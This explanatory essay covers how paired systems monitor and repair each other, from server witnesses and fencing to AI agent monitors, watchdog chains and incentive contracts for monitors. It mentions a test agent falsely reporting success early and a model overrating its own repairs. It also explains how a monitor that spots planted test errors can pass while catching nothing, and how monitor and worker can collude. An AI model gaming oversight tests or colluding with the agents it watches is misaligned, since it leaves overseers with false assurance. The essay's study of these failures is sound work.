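Servers can avoid split-brain without common knowledge if they follow a rule that never lets both be in charge. The usual rule requires a majority of three votes. Each server has one, and the third belongs to a witness, a small node that holds a vote but no data. If the link between the servers breaks, each requests the witness's vote. The server that gets it has two votes and may continue, and the other must stop. The servers can't both win, because any two majorities of three voters share at least one voter, and each voter votes only once in an election.

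When only the link between the servers has broken, neither server is faulty, and the witness can vote for whichever requests its vote first. Unlike the third unit in the ring of computers that test each other, the witness does not identify a faulty server, so it needs very little computing power and no ability to check the servers' work. It needs a separate link to each server, because a single cut could otherwise leave both without its vote. It also has to store its vote so that it doesn't vote for the other server after a restart.

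Losing the vote doesn't immediately stop the old primary. It may have frozen halfway through writing to a shared disk, and when it resumes, it may finish the write before it checks whether it is still the primary. Engineers prevent this by fencing, which means cutting off the suspect node. The new primary can use a power controller to switch off the old primary, a method nicknamed "shoot the other node in the head", or set the shared disk to reject the old primary's writes.

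Fencing stops the old primary from doing any more damage, so it no longer matters whether that server had really failed, even though fencing does not reveal this. Fencing sometimes shuts down a working server, and the order has to travel by a route that the original fault hasn't cut. Without a witness, two servers that lose contact may each try to fence the other, and if the power controllers carry out both orders, the whole service goes down. A shared disk that only one server can reserve resolves this conflict by accepting the first request, so the disk acts as a third party. A faulty server is also dangerous if it can fence its partner or overwrite its partner's state.

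### What a third vote adds to availability

Suppose that each node is up 99 percent of the time, that nodes fail independently, and that the links always work.

| Nodes that must be up | Calculation | Time in service | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single server | 0.99 | 99% | 88 hours |
| Both of two | 0.99² | 98.01% | 174 hours |
| At least two of three | 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |
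| At least one of two | 1 − 0.01² | 99.99% | 53 minutes |

Letting either server work alone gives the highest availability but allows split-brain when the link fails. Requiring both servers prevents split-brain but keeps the service down for twice as long as a single server would. Adding a witness makes the service almost as available as letting either server work alone, and prevents split-brain when the link fails.

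The 99.97 percent figure depends heavily on the three nodes failing independently. If a shared cause, such as a power cut in a building that houses all three, takes them down for an extra 0.1 percent of the time, availability falls to about 99.87 percent and downtime rises to more than 11 hours a year. The figure also holds only if the surviving server has up-to-date data, which the witness can't supply.

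The witness also needs monitoring, because users won't notice if it fails. The two servers will still have two votes between them, but each will need the other's vote, so availability will be only 98.01 percent until someone replaces the witness. The servers can detect a crash by exchanging heartbeats with the witness, but some faults don't stop the heartbeats.

### When the witness can reach both servers

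Alquraan and colleagues studied what goes wrong in practice when networks split. They collected 136 failures in 25 widely used systems, including databases, file systems and message queues. Of these, 88 came from developers' public issue trackers, 16 from reports by the Jepsen testing project, and 32 from the researchers' own tests. They searched the trackers for reports from 2011 onwards and excluded failures that developers had marked as minor or that an ordinary crash could also trigger. Two team members independently reviewed each case.

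The paper's count by system lists 104 catastrophic failures, such as lost data or system crashes. That is 76 percent of the total, although the text gives 80 percent. In 90 percent of cases, users received no error or warning, and 21 percent left damage that lasted after the network recovered. Cutting off a single node was enough to cause 88 percent of the failures. The procedure for choosing a leader, the node in charge, was involved in 40 percent. Its most common flaw was that the old and new leaders overlapped. Because the researchers looked for serious failures, these percentages don't show how often a network split does harm.

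In 29 percent of the failures, two groups of nodes lost contact with each other while a third could still reach both. A witness can make such a partial split worse. Alquraan and colleagues describe a MongoDB database cluster with two servers, A and B, and an arbiter that votes to break ties. The link between A and B breaks while A is in charge, but both can still reach the arbiter. B misses A's heartbeats, calls an election and wins, and the arbiter signals A to step down. A then misses three heartbeats from B, calls another election and wins. The two keep replacing each other until the link recovers, and since MongoDB serves no requests during an election, users often have no service.

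The arbiter in this case was working, neutral and able to reach both servers, but its voting rule did not take into account that the current leader was still running. In Elasticsearch, a search engine, a similar split let a third server support two leaders at once. Both accepted new data, and when the link recovered, one replaced its data with a copy of the other's.

The MongoDB servers would stop replacing each other if the witness never voted against a leader it could still reach, but this rule would also protect a leader that could reach only the witness. Alquraan and colleagues found this problem in ActiveMQ, a message system that uses a separate service, ZooKeeper, to keep track of its leader. When a partial split cut the leader off from its replicas but not from ZooKeeper, the leader couldn't pass on messages. The replicas didn't elect a new leader because ZooKeeper detected no failure,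 and the system hung. *Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, examined such failures in 13 systems and traced most of them to design flaws, which supports the finding that designers had overlooked partial splits.

### Healthy to the monitor, broken to the users

A server can also fail its users while its network works normally. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a server whose request-handling program is stuck while its heartbeat program still runs. The monitor receives every heartbeat and treats the server as healthy, but users get no answers. The paper defines a gray failure as a case in which at least one user of a system observes a problem while the system's own monitor observes none.

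| | User observes no problem | User observes a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor observes no problem** | No visible failure | Gray failure |
| **Monitor observes a problem** | Early warning or false alarm | Detected failure |

A witness that relies on heartbeats can miss the same failures that the two servers miss. In one type of incident on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) lost their outside network connection, for example because of a software bug. The monitor still received their heartbeats, which went through a program on the physical machine and took a route that still worked, so nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained.

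Repair can spread a gray failure if the monitor misidentifies the cause. In another Azure incident, a storage server was short of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager that assigned new data. The manager kept sending data until the server crashed. A restart made the server look healthy but freed no space, so the manager sent more data and the server crashed again. A failure detector eventually removed the server, which put more pressure on the remaining servers until they began to fail in the same way.

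Adding spare parts can also increase users' exposure to gray failures. Suppose a request needs answers from m servers, and each message crosses one of n network switches at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With four switches and 20 servers, that is 99.7 percent, so one switch that silently drops some messages can delay nearly every request. The network would route messages around a switch that stopped completely. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one silently drops messages.

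Huang and colleagues report from experience that gray failures cause most cloud incidents, but they give no count. They recommend that monitors measure more than heartbeats and send test traffic that resembles real use. But no monitor can reproduce every user's view, and too many tests can overload a system that is already degraded.

They also suggest combining observations from many parts of a system, which can help locate a fault as well as detect it. When a virtual machine on Azure loses its disk, the cause may lie in computing, storage or the network, and the teams responsible have sometimes blamed each other because none had clear evidence. Engineers compared disk failures across many machines with a map of the network and traced many of the failures to overloaded storage or to switches that had restarted unexpectedly. A single pair of servers doesn't produce enough observations for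 this.

### A correct vote and diverging data

Even when a majority chooses a single leader, the data can end up in two versions. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how this happened at the company, which hosts software projects. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut the connection between its main data centre on the US East Coast and the rest of its network for 43 seconds. GitHub used software called Orchestrator to choose the primary server for each group of databases. Orchestrator ran on nodes in several places, which made decisions by majority. The nodes on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and made West Coast servers the primaries.

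When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the West Coast servers. But the East Coast servers had accepted a few seconds of writes they had not yet copied to the West Coast. Each side now had data the other lacked, so engineers couldn't safely switch back. By the time they were working out what to do, the West Coast servers had accepted nearly 40 minutes of writes.

The engineers decided to keep those writes and rebuild the East Coast databases from backups and West Coast data. Meanwhile, many East Coast applications had to send each database request across the country, which made the site unusable for many people. GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes after a 43-second break. One of its busiest database groups had 954 writes stranded on the East Coast. GitHub reported that no user data was lost, but it was still reconciling some writes by hand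 when it published its account.

Orchestrator had worked as configured. The vote established which servers should be in charge, but not whether they had all the data. The East Coast servers could have waited for the West Coast to confirm each write before accepting it, but every write would have needed a cross-country round trip, the kind of delay that crippled the site during the outage. GitHub decided instead to stop Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions. This prevents the same switch from happening again, but if a region loses its connection, the rest of the network may not be able to reach any primary there.

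GitHub also planned to cause failures on purpose to see how its systems responded. A deliberate failure is a planted error for a group of servers, and it can reveal flaws in the witness and the voting rules as well as in the servers. Alquraan and colleagues built a testing tool that cuts chosen links, sends a few requests to both sides and checks whether the data is still correct. It found 32 failures in seven systems, 30 of them catastrophic. They estimate that tests of this kind could reproduce 93 percent of the failures in their study. Three nodes would be enough for 83 percent, and five for the rest.

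## Two machines that repair each other by copying

When two servers disagree, an engineer can copy one server's software over the other's. Machines can also do this to each other without an engineer. Yoshiteru Ishida, a computer scientist at Toyohashi University of Technology, has studied networks that work this way, which he calls self-repair networks. Each node is either normal or abnormal, and it repairs a neighbour by copying its own software onto it. In *Dynamics of Self-Repair Networks of Several Types*, Ishida (2015) calls repair by copying a double-edged sword because a normal node can cure an abnormal neighbour, but an abnormal node can spoil a normal one.

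### The smallest case

Suppose two nodes hold different versions of a program, one good and one bad, and neither can prove which is which. A coin toss decides which node overwrites the other. After this first copy, both nodes are good with probability 1/2 and both are bad with probability 1/2. The nodes now agree, but the average number of good nodes is still one.

The nodes have to copy one at a time for this to happen. If both copied at the same moment, they would swap versions, and the pair would still have one good node and one bad one.

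With three nodes, let p₂ be the chance that all end up good if two are good now, and p₁ the chance if only one is. A copy between two nodes with the same version changes nothing. A copy between a good node and a bad one is equally likely to go either way, so:

- p₂ = ½ × 1 + ½ × p₁
- p₁ = ½ × p₂ + ½ × 0

The solution is p₂ = 2/3 and p₁ = 1/3. In general, if k of n nodes are good, random copying makes them all good with probability k/n, because no step changes the average number of good nodes.

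Majority copying does better. A program compares the three versions and copies the one that two nodes share onto the third, so two good nodes always repair a bad third. But if two nodes share a bad version, majority copying always destroys the last good one, whereas random copying would have saved the network one time in three. A pair can't use the method because two differing versions have one vote each, the same tie that occurs when two computers each report the other as faulty.

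A trusted master copy can be kept outside the pair, where neither node can alter it. Even when both nodes are bad, an engineer can reinstall the software on both from this copy without having to locate the fault.

| Good nodes at the start | Method | Chance that all end up good | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Random copying | 1/2 | Either node is equally likely to copy first |
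| 2 of 3 | Random copying | 2/3 | Good and bad nodes are equally likely to overwrite each other |
| 2 of 3 | Majority copying | 1 | Most nodes are good and hold the same version, and a bad node can't block the repair |
| 0 of 2 | Trusted master copy | 1 | The master is good, and a bad node can't interfere with the installation |

All four results also assume that copies are exact and that the fault is in the software, because copying a good program onto a machine won't repair its hardware.

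A master copy is easier to check than a running node because it doesn't change. An engineer can compute its checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does, and compare it with one stored elsewhere. A match shows that the file is the same as before, but not that it was good to begin with, and any bug in it will be copied to both nodes. The master also can't restore anything newer than itself. A bank could use it to restore software, but not balances that have changed since the copy was made.

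### Giving the good nodes an edge

Suppose a bad node overwrites a good one ρ times as often as the reverse. A pair with one good node then ends up all good with probability 1/(1 + ρ). If there are n nodes, any of which can copy onto any other, one at a time, and k of them start out good, the gambler's ruin formula gives the probability that all n end up good as (1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρⁿ).

| How often bad overwrites good, compared with the reverse (ρ) | Pair, one good | 100 nodes, 50 good |
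|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 48% | 0.8% |

A slight edge hardly matters to a pair, but it almost decides the outcome for a hundred nodes.

Ishida and his colleagues found a threshold in simulated networks too. In *Epidemic models and a self-repairing network with a simple lattice*, Aoki and Ishida (2008) studied the critical point at which a network can eliminate its faulty nodes, and compared it with models of epidemics. In the simplest epidemic models, a disease dies out if each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other before recovering. However, in the simulations in *Synchrony in a self-repair network with a simple lattice*, Tokumitsu and Ishida (2008) found a critical point when the nodes changed state at the same time, but none when they changed at different times.

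Ishida (2015), in *Self-Repair Networks and the Self-Recognition Model*, found that repair works better when nodes test their neighbours first, although testing hampers repair in some cases and has an optimum frequency. For a pair, the benefit depends on how the bad node behaves. Suppose a good node always tests correctly, as in the model of Preparata and colleagues, and so overwrites its bad partner on every turn it takes. If the bad node reports at random, it overwrites its partner on only half of its turns, so ρ is 1/2 and the pair ends up good with probability 2/3. If the bad node always reports a fault, that probability falls back to 1/2.

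Alternatively, each node can repair only itself. Ishida and Tanabe (2010), in *Asymmetry in Repairing and Infection*, compare this with mutual repair in a network where faults can also spread by infection. Under self-repair, an abnormal node can't harm its neighbours by repairing them, but normal nodes can't repair it either. Self-repair therefore suits faults that leave the repair program intact. If the program succeeds half the time, a node has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being abnormal after ten attempts, but more attempts won't help if the fault has disabled the program.

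Agents with separate interests may also refuse to repair each other. Ishida's *Incentives for Repair in Self-Repair Networks* models two nodes as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Suppose a node loses 1 point by making a repair and gains 3 by receiving one. If both repair, each gains 2 points, but each would be 1 point better off not repairing its partner, so neither repairs and both get nothing. Two servers with the same owner avoid this because the owner can program both to make repairs.

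### VIGIL and the agent it maintains

Developers have started to build similar arrangements for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling other programs. Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, describes a system that maintains another agent but does none of that agent's work. It reads the agent's log, typically for the past day, and uses fixed rules to label each event with an emotion, such as frustration for a failure or relief for a success. The labels lose half their weight every 12 hours. VIGIL treats strong negative labels as faults and drafts changes to the agent's instructions and code.

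VIGIL has much less power over its partner than one of Ishida's nodes has. It may rewrite only one marked section of its partner's instructions, and it must leave the section that defines the partner's core identity unchanged, byte for byte. It writes its code changes to separate files for someone to review and apply.

Cruz tested VIGIL on Robin-A, an artificial agent built for the test. Robin-A set 12 reminders and announced success each time before the reminder service had confirmed it. After the changes, it no longer did so. Cruz also reports that the average delay fell from 97 seconds to 8, but acknowledges that delays could not be reliably computed from the earlier logs, which mixed local and universal time. Twelve reminders from one artificial agent are also little evidence of how VIGIL would cope with a real one.

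During the test, VIGIL's own diagnostic tool crashed. VIGIL recorded the error, suggested two ways to fix it and continued with a provisional diagnosis. Cruz calls this self-repair and claims that it required no external intervention, but he also reports that the fix was manual. VIGIL could locate the fault itself because the crash produced an error message naming the function responsible. If the tool had kept running but given wrong diagnoses, it would have produced no such message.

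The version of *VIGIL* that Cruz presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) monitors a whole fleet of agents and uses a language model only to write the code changes. In a comparison with 20 agents over seven episodes, it was the only one of four systems to detect new kinds of failure, and none of the four raised a false alarm. Cruz also had it propose repairs for 100 recorded runs of a programming agent. All 100 changes ran without error, but that doesn't show that they fixed the problems. The evidence that they did is an average score of 4.20 out of 5 from another language model, Claude. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored its own repairs about a point too high, which is a reason not to let a repairer grade its own work.

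### Recomputing the answer before rolling back

Ordinary code can catch some of an agent's mistakes without another language model. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used code to recompute an agent's stated total from its tool results. If the tools returned prices of $40 and $25 and the agent reported a total of $75, the code would get $65 and flag the run. A second check, for coverage, tests whether the agent made every required tool call.

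Dubey compared these checks with a statistical monitor that learns what healthy runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from the pattern.

| | Failures caught | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in the same set of runs, so the results could have overstated how well the checks work. On 120 new runs with the checks unchanged, recomputation caught 54 percent of failures by itself and 93 percent when combined with the coverage check, again with no false alarms. When Dubey calibrated the statistical monitor on one language model and applied it to another, it did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs.

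Dubey restarted each flagged run from the last step where the agent had gathered facts. Retrying alone recovered 16 percent of the failed runs, and telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45 percent. Giving it the values the check computed recovered only 36 percent, although nearly half of those hints contained the correct total. Dubey tried each method three times on the same 55 failed runs. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only naming the failed check was clearly better than retrying alone. Over all 120 runs, it raised the success rate from 52 to 73 percent and spoiled no correct answers, because the checks had flagged none.

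Using the statistical monitor to trigger repairs would have been riskier. If the agent had retried the task after each of the monitor's 11 false alarms, and the retries had succeeded about half the time, as its first attempts did, it would have lost about five correct answers. The loss might have been smaller, since the tasks it got right the first time were probably easier.

Recomputation works as a third party here because it doesn't share the agent's tendency to make arithmetic mistakes. But it takes the tool results as given, so if a tool returns a plausible wrong price, the check confirms the wrong total. Catching that error requires an outside source for the price. Retrying a broken tool doesn't help either, because the agent gets the same bad result. So when a tool returns a result that has no valid form, Dubey's system refers the problem elsewhere instead of attempting a repair. The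 tests used simple tasks whose answers ordinary code could recompute, which leaves out much of what people use agents for.

Repeated repairs can make things worse when the check is unreliable. If an agent reworks a correct answer five times, with a 10 percent chance of spoiling it each time, the answer has a 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, chance of staying correct throughout. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tested a rule for deciding when to stop, on a deliberately difficult set-up based on school mathematics problems. Compared with always doing five rounds of repair, the rule raised the share of valid final answers by 60.6 percentage points and used fewer than one round on average.

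A successful repair doesn't necessarily show which agent was at fault. *DoVer* (2025), a study of how to debug teams of AI agents, found that several changes could each make the same failed task succeed. For example, if one agent passes on an ambiguous date and another misreads it, correcting either agent solves the problem.

### Gas Town's chain of watchdogs

Gas Town, software for running many AI coding agents at once, puts several monitors in a chain. Gas Town's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain*, a design document, describes three levels above the working agents:

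1. The Daemon, an ordinary program that can't interpret what an agent is doing, starts Boot every three minutes.
2. Boot, an AI agent, checks on the Deacon, chooses whether to start it, wake it or leave it alone, and then exits.
3. The Deacon, a long-running AI agent, patrols the agents assigned to each project.

The designers considered letting the Deacon monitor itself, but a Deacon that hangs can't detect that it has hung. They also considered leaving everything to the Daemon, but an ordinary program can't easily tell an agent that is stuck from one that is thinking. Boot can read the Deacon's screen, and it starts afresh each time, so it doesn't carry over confusion from earlier rounds. However, Boot and the Deacon are both AI agents, so if they run on the same language model, they may misread a situation in the same way.

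The Deacon updates a heartbeat file at the start of each patrol. If the file is more than 15 minutes old, Boot sends the Deacon a message to wake it. When the terminal software that displays the agents' screens is unavailable, simple code takes over from Boot. It can't read the screen or send messages, so it restarts the Deacon when the heartbeat is stale. A restart is more drastic than Boot's message and is based on less evidence, so it may interrupt a Deacon that was only slow.

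The Daemon also checks the Deacon's heartbeat directly in case Boot fails. But the document lists a bug in which the Daemon treats a dead agent as alive because it checks only whether the agent's terminal session is open. The last resort is mail to a human overseer, who has to read it. The Daemon itself, a simple program at the top of the chain, is supposed to restart automatically, but the document doesn't name what restarts it.

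### Why a repair needs more evidence than an alarm

Let p be the probability that a suspect is faulty, G the gain from acting if it is, and L the loss from acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average if pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p > L/(G + L).

For an alarm, L is only the loss from an unnecessary inspection. If L is 1 and G, the gain from catching a real fault, is 99, the alarm is worthwhile whenever p is above 1 percent. When exactly one of two nodes is bad, overwriting the bad one gains a good node and overwriting the good one loses a good node. Counted in good nodes, G and L are equal, and p must exceed 50 percent, so two nodes that accuse each other have no reason to prefer copying in either direction. Losing the last good copy is usually much worse than failing to gain a second. If it is nine times as bad, p must exceed 90 percent.

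A wrong repair also destroys the evidence that would reveal it. Before the copy, comparing the two versions shows that something is wrong. If the bad version overwrites the good one, the two match, so the comparison no longer detects a problem, and there may be no good version left to restore. Weaker evidence can justify fencing, because switching off a suspect node leaves its disk unchanged. A repairer can get some of the same protection by saving the version it is about to overwrite where neither node can alter it, and deleting it only after an outside check has passed the new one.

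## A worker, a monitor and an owner who tests the monitor

Suppose a worker makes no mistakes for 100 days. A monitor who checks the work carefully reports "fine" 100 times, and so does a monitor who never looks. The owner can't tell from these reports which kind of monitor they have, and another 1,000 days without mistakes wouldn't help.

An owner who reads only the reports is slightly worse off, because they don't know that the worker made no mistakes. Suppose the worker makes a mistake on one day in 1,000 and a careful monitor always catches it. The careful monitor then has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 percent, chance of reporting "fine" 100 days in a row, while an idle monitor is certain to. Over 1,000 days, the careful monitor's chance of reporting "fine" every day falls to 37 percent. A long run of "fine" reports is therefore weak evidence that the monitor is idle, unless the owner has another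 reason to trust the worker.

### What planted errors show

An owner can learn more by planting errors. If a monitor catches each error independently with probability q, the chance that it catches all 30 planted errors is q³⁰. This is 5 percent when q is about 0.905, so a monitor with a lower detection rate would catch all 30 less than one time in 20. Catching all 30 therefore puts the detection rate above about 90 percent at 95 percent confidence.

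| Planted errors caught | Lower limit on the detection rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 28 of 30 | 80% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

These limits apply to real faults only if the monitor can't tell them from planted ones. A monitor who recognises the planted faults can report all 30 and ignore everything else, scoring perfectly on the test while detecting no real faults.

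Many organisations plant errors. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens and sends testers through with hidden weapons. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, pays people to judge images and mixes in some whose quality is already known. Internal investigators in US police departments dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether they would hand in the wallets with all the money. Rahman uses these cases to show that such tests are common, not to measure how well they work. For example, an inspector could pick out the bomb images by learning that they have sharper edges than real luggage.

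### When the two agents test each other

Suppose there is no owner, and agents A and B each plant 30 errors in their own work for the other to find. If B reports all 30, A has good evidence that B is watching. But if A claims that B missed five, B can't check whether A planted them. A can also hide a real mistake by calling it a test after B reports it.

The agents can settle these disputes without a third party. Before the test, A gives B an encrypted list of the planted errors in a form that A can't alter later, and B signs each report. When A reveals the key, both can compare the list with the reports.

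The list doesn't show whether the planted errors were as hard to find as real ones. It doesn't help an outsider much either, because A and B could have told each other the answers in advance. Their lists and reports would then look the same as those of two agents that watch closely, just as two faulty computers can each report that the other is working. Planting errors in live work is also risky, because A has to remove any that B misses, and a faulty A may not.

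### Paying a monitor to look

Planted errors can also give a monitor a reason to watch. Rahman begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting. A flat wage also gives him no reason to count. Rahman's solution is for Ann to sometimes take money from the till in secret and pay Bob only if his report matches what she did.

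The full model, published in the American Economic Review in 2012, has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday $1 worth of effort, and monitoring costs Robinson the same. If Robinson monitors, he learns for certain whether Friday worked. If he rests, his observation is no more informative than a coin toss. Nobody else sees what Robinson observes.

The owner can't get Friday to work every day. If Friday always worked, Robinson would report this without looking, and Friday would then have no reason to work. So the owner asks Friday to work with probability μ and otherwise secretly asks him to shirk. The owner also asks Robinson to monitor with probability σ, without telling him what Friday has been asked to do. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, the payments are:

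| What the owner asked for | Share of days | If Robinson reports that Friday worked | If Robinson reports that Friday shirked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson to monitor, Friday to work | 9% | $1.11 (1/μ) to Robinson, $10 (1/σ) to Friday | Nothing |
| Robinson to monitor, Friday to shirk | 1% | Nothing | $10 (1/(1 − μ)) to Robinson, nothing to Friday |
| Robinson to rest | 90% | Nothing | Nothing |

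When the owner asks Robinson to monitor, he can obey or save himself $1 of effort by resting and guessing.

| Robinson's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and report truthfully | 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 | $2 |
| Rest and report that Friday worked | $1 + 0.9 × $1.11 | $2 |
| Rest and report that Friday shirked | $1 + 0.1 × $10 | $2 |

All three choices are worth the same to Robinson, so he is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Friday is also indifferent when the owner asks him to work, because working earns him a one in ten chance of $10, which is worth $1, and shirking saves him $1 of effort.

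Even a little real shirking upsets this balance. Suppose Friday shirks on 5 percent of the days when the owner asked him to work. If Robinson monitors, he will truthfully report the shirking, and the contract will pay him nothing on those days because his report doesn't match the owner's request. Monitoring is now worth $1.95 to him, while resting and reporting that Friday worked is still worth $2. If the owner raises all payments by 10 percent, monitoring becomes the better choice, at about $2.15 against $2.10. Rahman notes that larger payments can make obeying strictly better than disobeying for everyone.

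Paying more for the rarer answer keeps the cost down. If the owner paid Robinson the same amount for any correct report, he could guess "worked" without looking and be right nine times in ten. Looking would raise his chance of payment by only 10 percentage points, so he would need $10 for each correct report to cover $1 of effort. Under Rahman's contract, he earns $2 on average on a monitored day.

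The owner also loses the work that Friday would have done if the test hadn't required him to shirk. Rahman suggests that the owner could avoid this loss by asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as change the colour of his socks. But a monitor who notices socks may not notice poor work, so this is a weaker test of how well the monitor watches Friday's work.

By making the secret requests to shirk and the monitoring rarer, the owner can get as close as they like to a firm where Friday always works and Robinson always rests, but the payments grow. With μ = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, Friday's pay for a monitored day of work rises to $100, and so does Robinson's for spotting a day of requested shirking, which would happen about once every 27 years. Rahman acknowledges that real payments may have an upper limit. The scheme also relies on Robinson and Friday responding to money as the model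 assumes. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) makes the same assumption about AI agents and models a supervising agent that needs its own incentives to monitor the others.

### Why the worker can't run the test

Suppose Friday owned the firm and ran the contract himself. He would have to write down "work" or "shirk" in secret and then act on it. But if he wrote "work" and then shirked, Robinson would truthfully report the shirking, and Friday wouldn't have to pay Robinson. Friday would also tell Robinson when to monitor, so he would know which days he could safely shirk. Robinson can't be the owner either, because he would be better off never confirming that Friday had worked.

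An outside owner doesn't prevent collusion. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, Robinson can rest and still give the right answer, which raises his expected value on a monitored day from $2 to $3. To the owner, Robinson appears to catch every planted error. On days when the owner asked for work, Friday can shirk and still have a one in ten chance of $10, so his expected value doubles to $2.

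Rahman points out that Robinson and Friday may fail to collude, because if each expects the other to ignore such tips, neither gains by offering one. He also describes payments that make tips unreliable. On monitored days, the owner pays Friday whenever Robinson reports that Friday worked, even if the owner had asked Friday to shirk. Friday then has a reason to tell Robinson "I was asked to work" every time. But no payment scheme can stop Robinson from paying Friday to tell the truth. Rahman says preventing this requires another worker, whom he calls Saturday.

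### Who monitors the owner?

Rahman answers the regress of monitors by arguing that some lapses don't need monitoring. The owner's secret requests reveal lapses that change Robinson's reports. If a lapse never changes the reports, whatever Friday does, Robinson still detects shirking as well as he should. For example, Robinson might watch from a tree with a telescope when he is supposed to walk to the field. If his reports are the same either way, the owner loses nothing. Robinson might then find an even easier method, and then another, but his options are finite, so he must eventually reach one that he has no reason to abandon.

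To examine whether the owner also needs monitoring, Rahman uses a version with two workers, Friday and Saturday. The owner usually asks both to work and occasionally asks one, chosen at random, to shirk. Robinson pays the workers. If his report is wrong about one of them, he pays a penalty to the other, and if it is wrong about both, he pays both a very large penalty. All the money stays among the three of them, so the owner neither gains nor loses from the result. Making requests and reading reports also takes the owner no effort, so Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor the owner.

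The owner in this version is a neutral third party, which stops the regress as far as honesty is concerned, but the owner can still make mistakes. An owner who mixes up the list of requests would punish Robinson for correct reports, and one whose "random" requests follow a pattern would let him guess the answers.

### The contract without the owner's secret

Rahman also describes a contract in which Friday's own report replaces the owner's secret requests. Friday chooses for himself, at random, to shirk one day in ten, and afterwards reports whether he worked. Before he sees the result, Robinson has to declare whether he monitored, and he then reports what he saw. The payments are as before, except that neither man gets anything if their reports conflict.

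Rahman notes that Robinson and Friday could write this contract by themselves if they could commit to destroying or selling value. The money they forfeit has to leave the pair, because if it went to Robinson, for example, he would gain by contradicting Friday. They still need some way to enforce that commitment, but enforcing it doesn't require watching anyone or judging who is right.

This is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. Friday knows when he shirked. If Robinson monitored him on 30 of those days and reported correctly every time, with no hints from Friday, then Friday has the same evidence about Robinson's watching as an owner who planted 30 errors. But if Friday shirks one day in ten and Robinson monitors one day in ten, collecting those 30 reports takes about 3,000 days, or more than eight years.

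The weak form holds because the result depends on Friday, who has to choose at random between working and shirking and keep his choice secret. He also has to be exactly indifferent between the two, or he would always do the one he prefers. When an owner makes the requests, larger payments can give Friday a clear reason to obey each one. The contract gives only Robinson a reason to watch, so two agents that want to monitor each other would need a second contract with the roles reversed.

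An outsider learns much less than Friday does. Suppose Robinson always claims to have monitored and both men always report that Friday worked, while neither makes any effort. Robinson gets $2.11 a day, including the effort he saves, and Friday gets $11. Neither gains by changing his report alone, since mismatched reports pay nothing. Someone reading the reports can't tell this from Friday working hard and Robinson monitoring carefully, except by the suspicious lack of shirking, and the two men could easily fake some. If an owner had secretly asked Friday to shirk on some days, Robinson would have been caught the first time he reported work on one of them.

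### When two players disagree

In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, so they can reward or punish what happened earlier. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, studied games where only some of the others can observe each player, and observers can announce what they saw. They proved that if at least two others observe each player, sufficiently patient players can sustain practically any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone, including efficient cooperation.

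With two observers, the group can compare their announcements, so an observer who lies risks being contradicted. In a pair, each player has only one observer. The smallest group that meets the condition is three players who all watch each other, which is also the number needed to locate one faulty computer. The theorem shows that two observers are enough, but it doesn't show that a pair must fail.

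Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, shows how two players can still monitor each other when one day's signal reveals little. In one of his examples, a player sees a good signal with probability 0.6 on a day when the partner cooperates and 0.3 otherwise. Over a year, a partner who always cooperates produces about 219 good signals and one who never does produces about 110, so the player can tell them apart almost perfectly.

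The difficulty comes when the players have to report what they saw. Each player's signals are private, so there is no precise evidence that a report is a lie. If two players send messages that would rarely occur together by chance, one of them has probably lied, but neither can tell which of them is more suspicious. In Sugaya's solution, both then stop cooperating for a long time. This threat can discourage lying without identifying the liar. Similarly, a fail-silent pair of processors shuts down both when their outputs differ. The punishment hurts the honest player along with the liar, and sometimes an unlucky coincidence triggers it when neither has lied.

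### Checking claims that are almost never false

A practical version of Robinson's problem arises in blockchains. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and having all of them process every transaction is slow. A rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts the results to the main chain. In an optimistic rollup, a result stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. If someone does, a program on the main chain settles the dispute by narrowing it down to one step. A single honest checker is enough to stop a false result. But when false results are very rare, checking costs money and rarely finds anything, so checkers have little reason to continue. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma.

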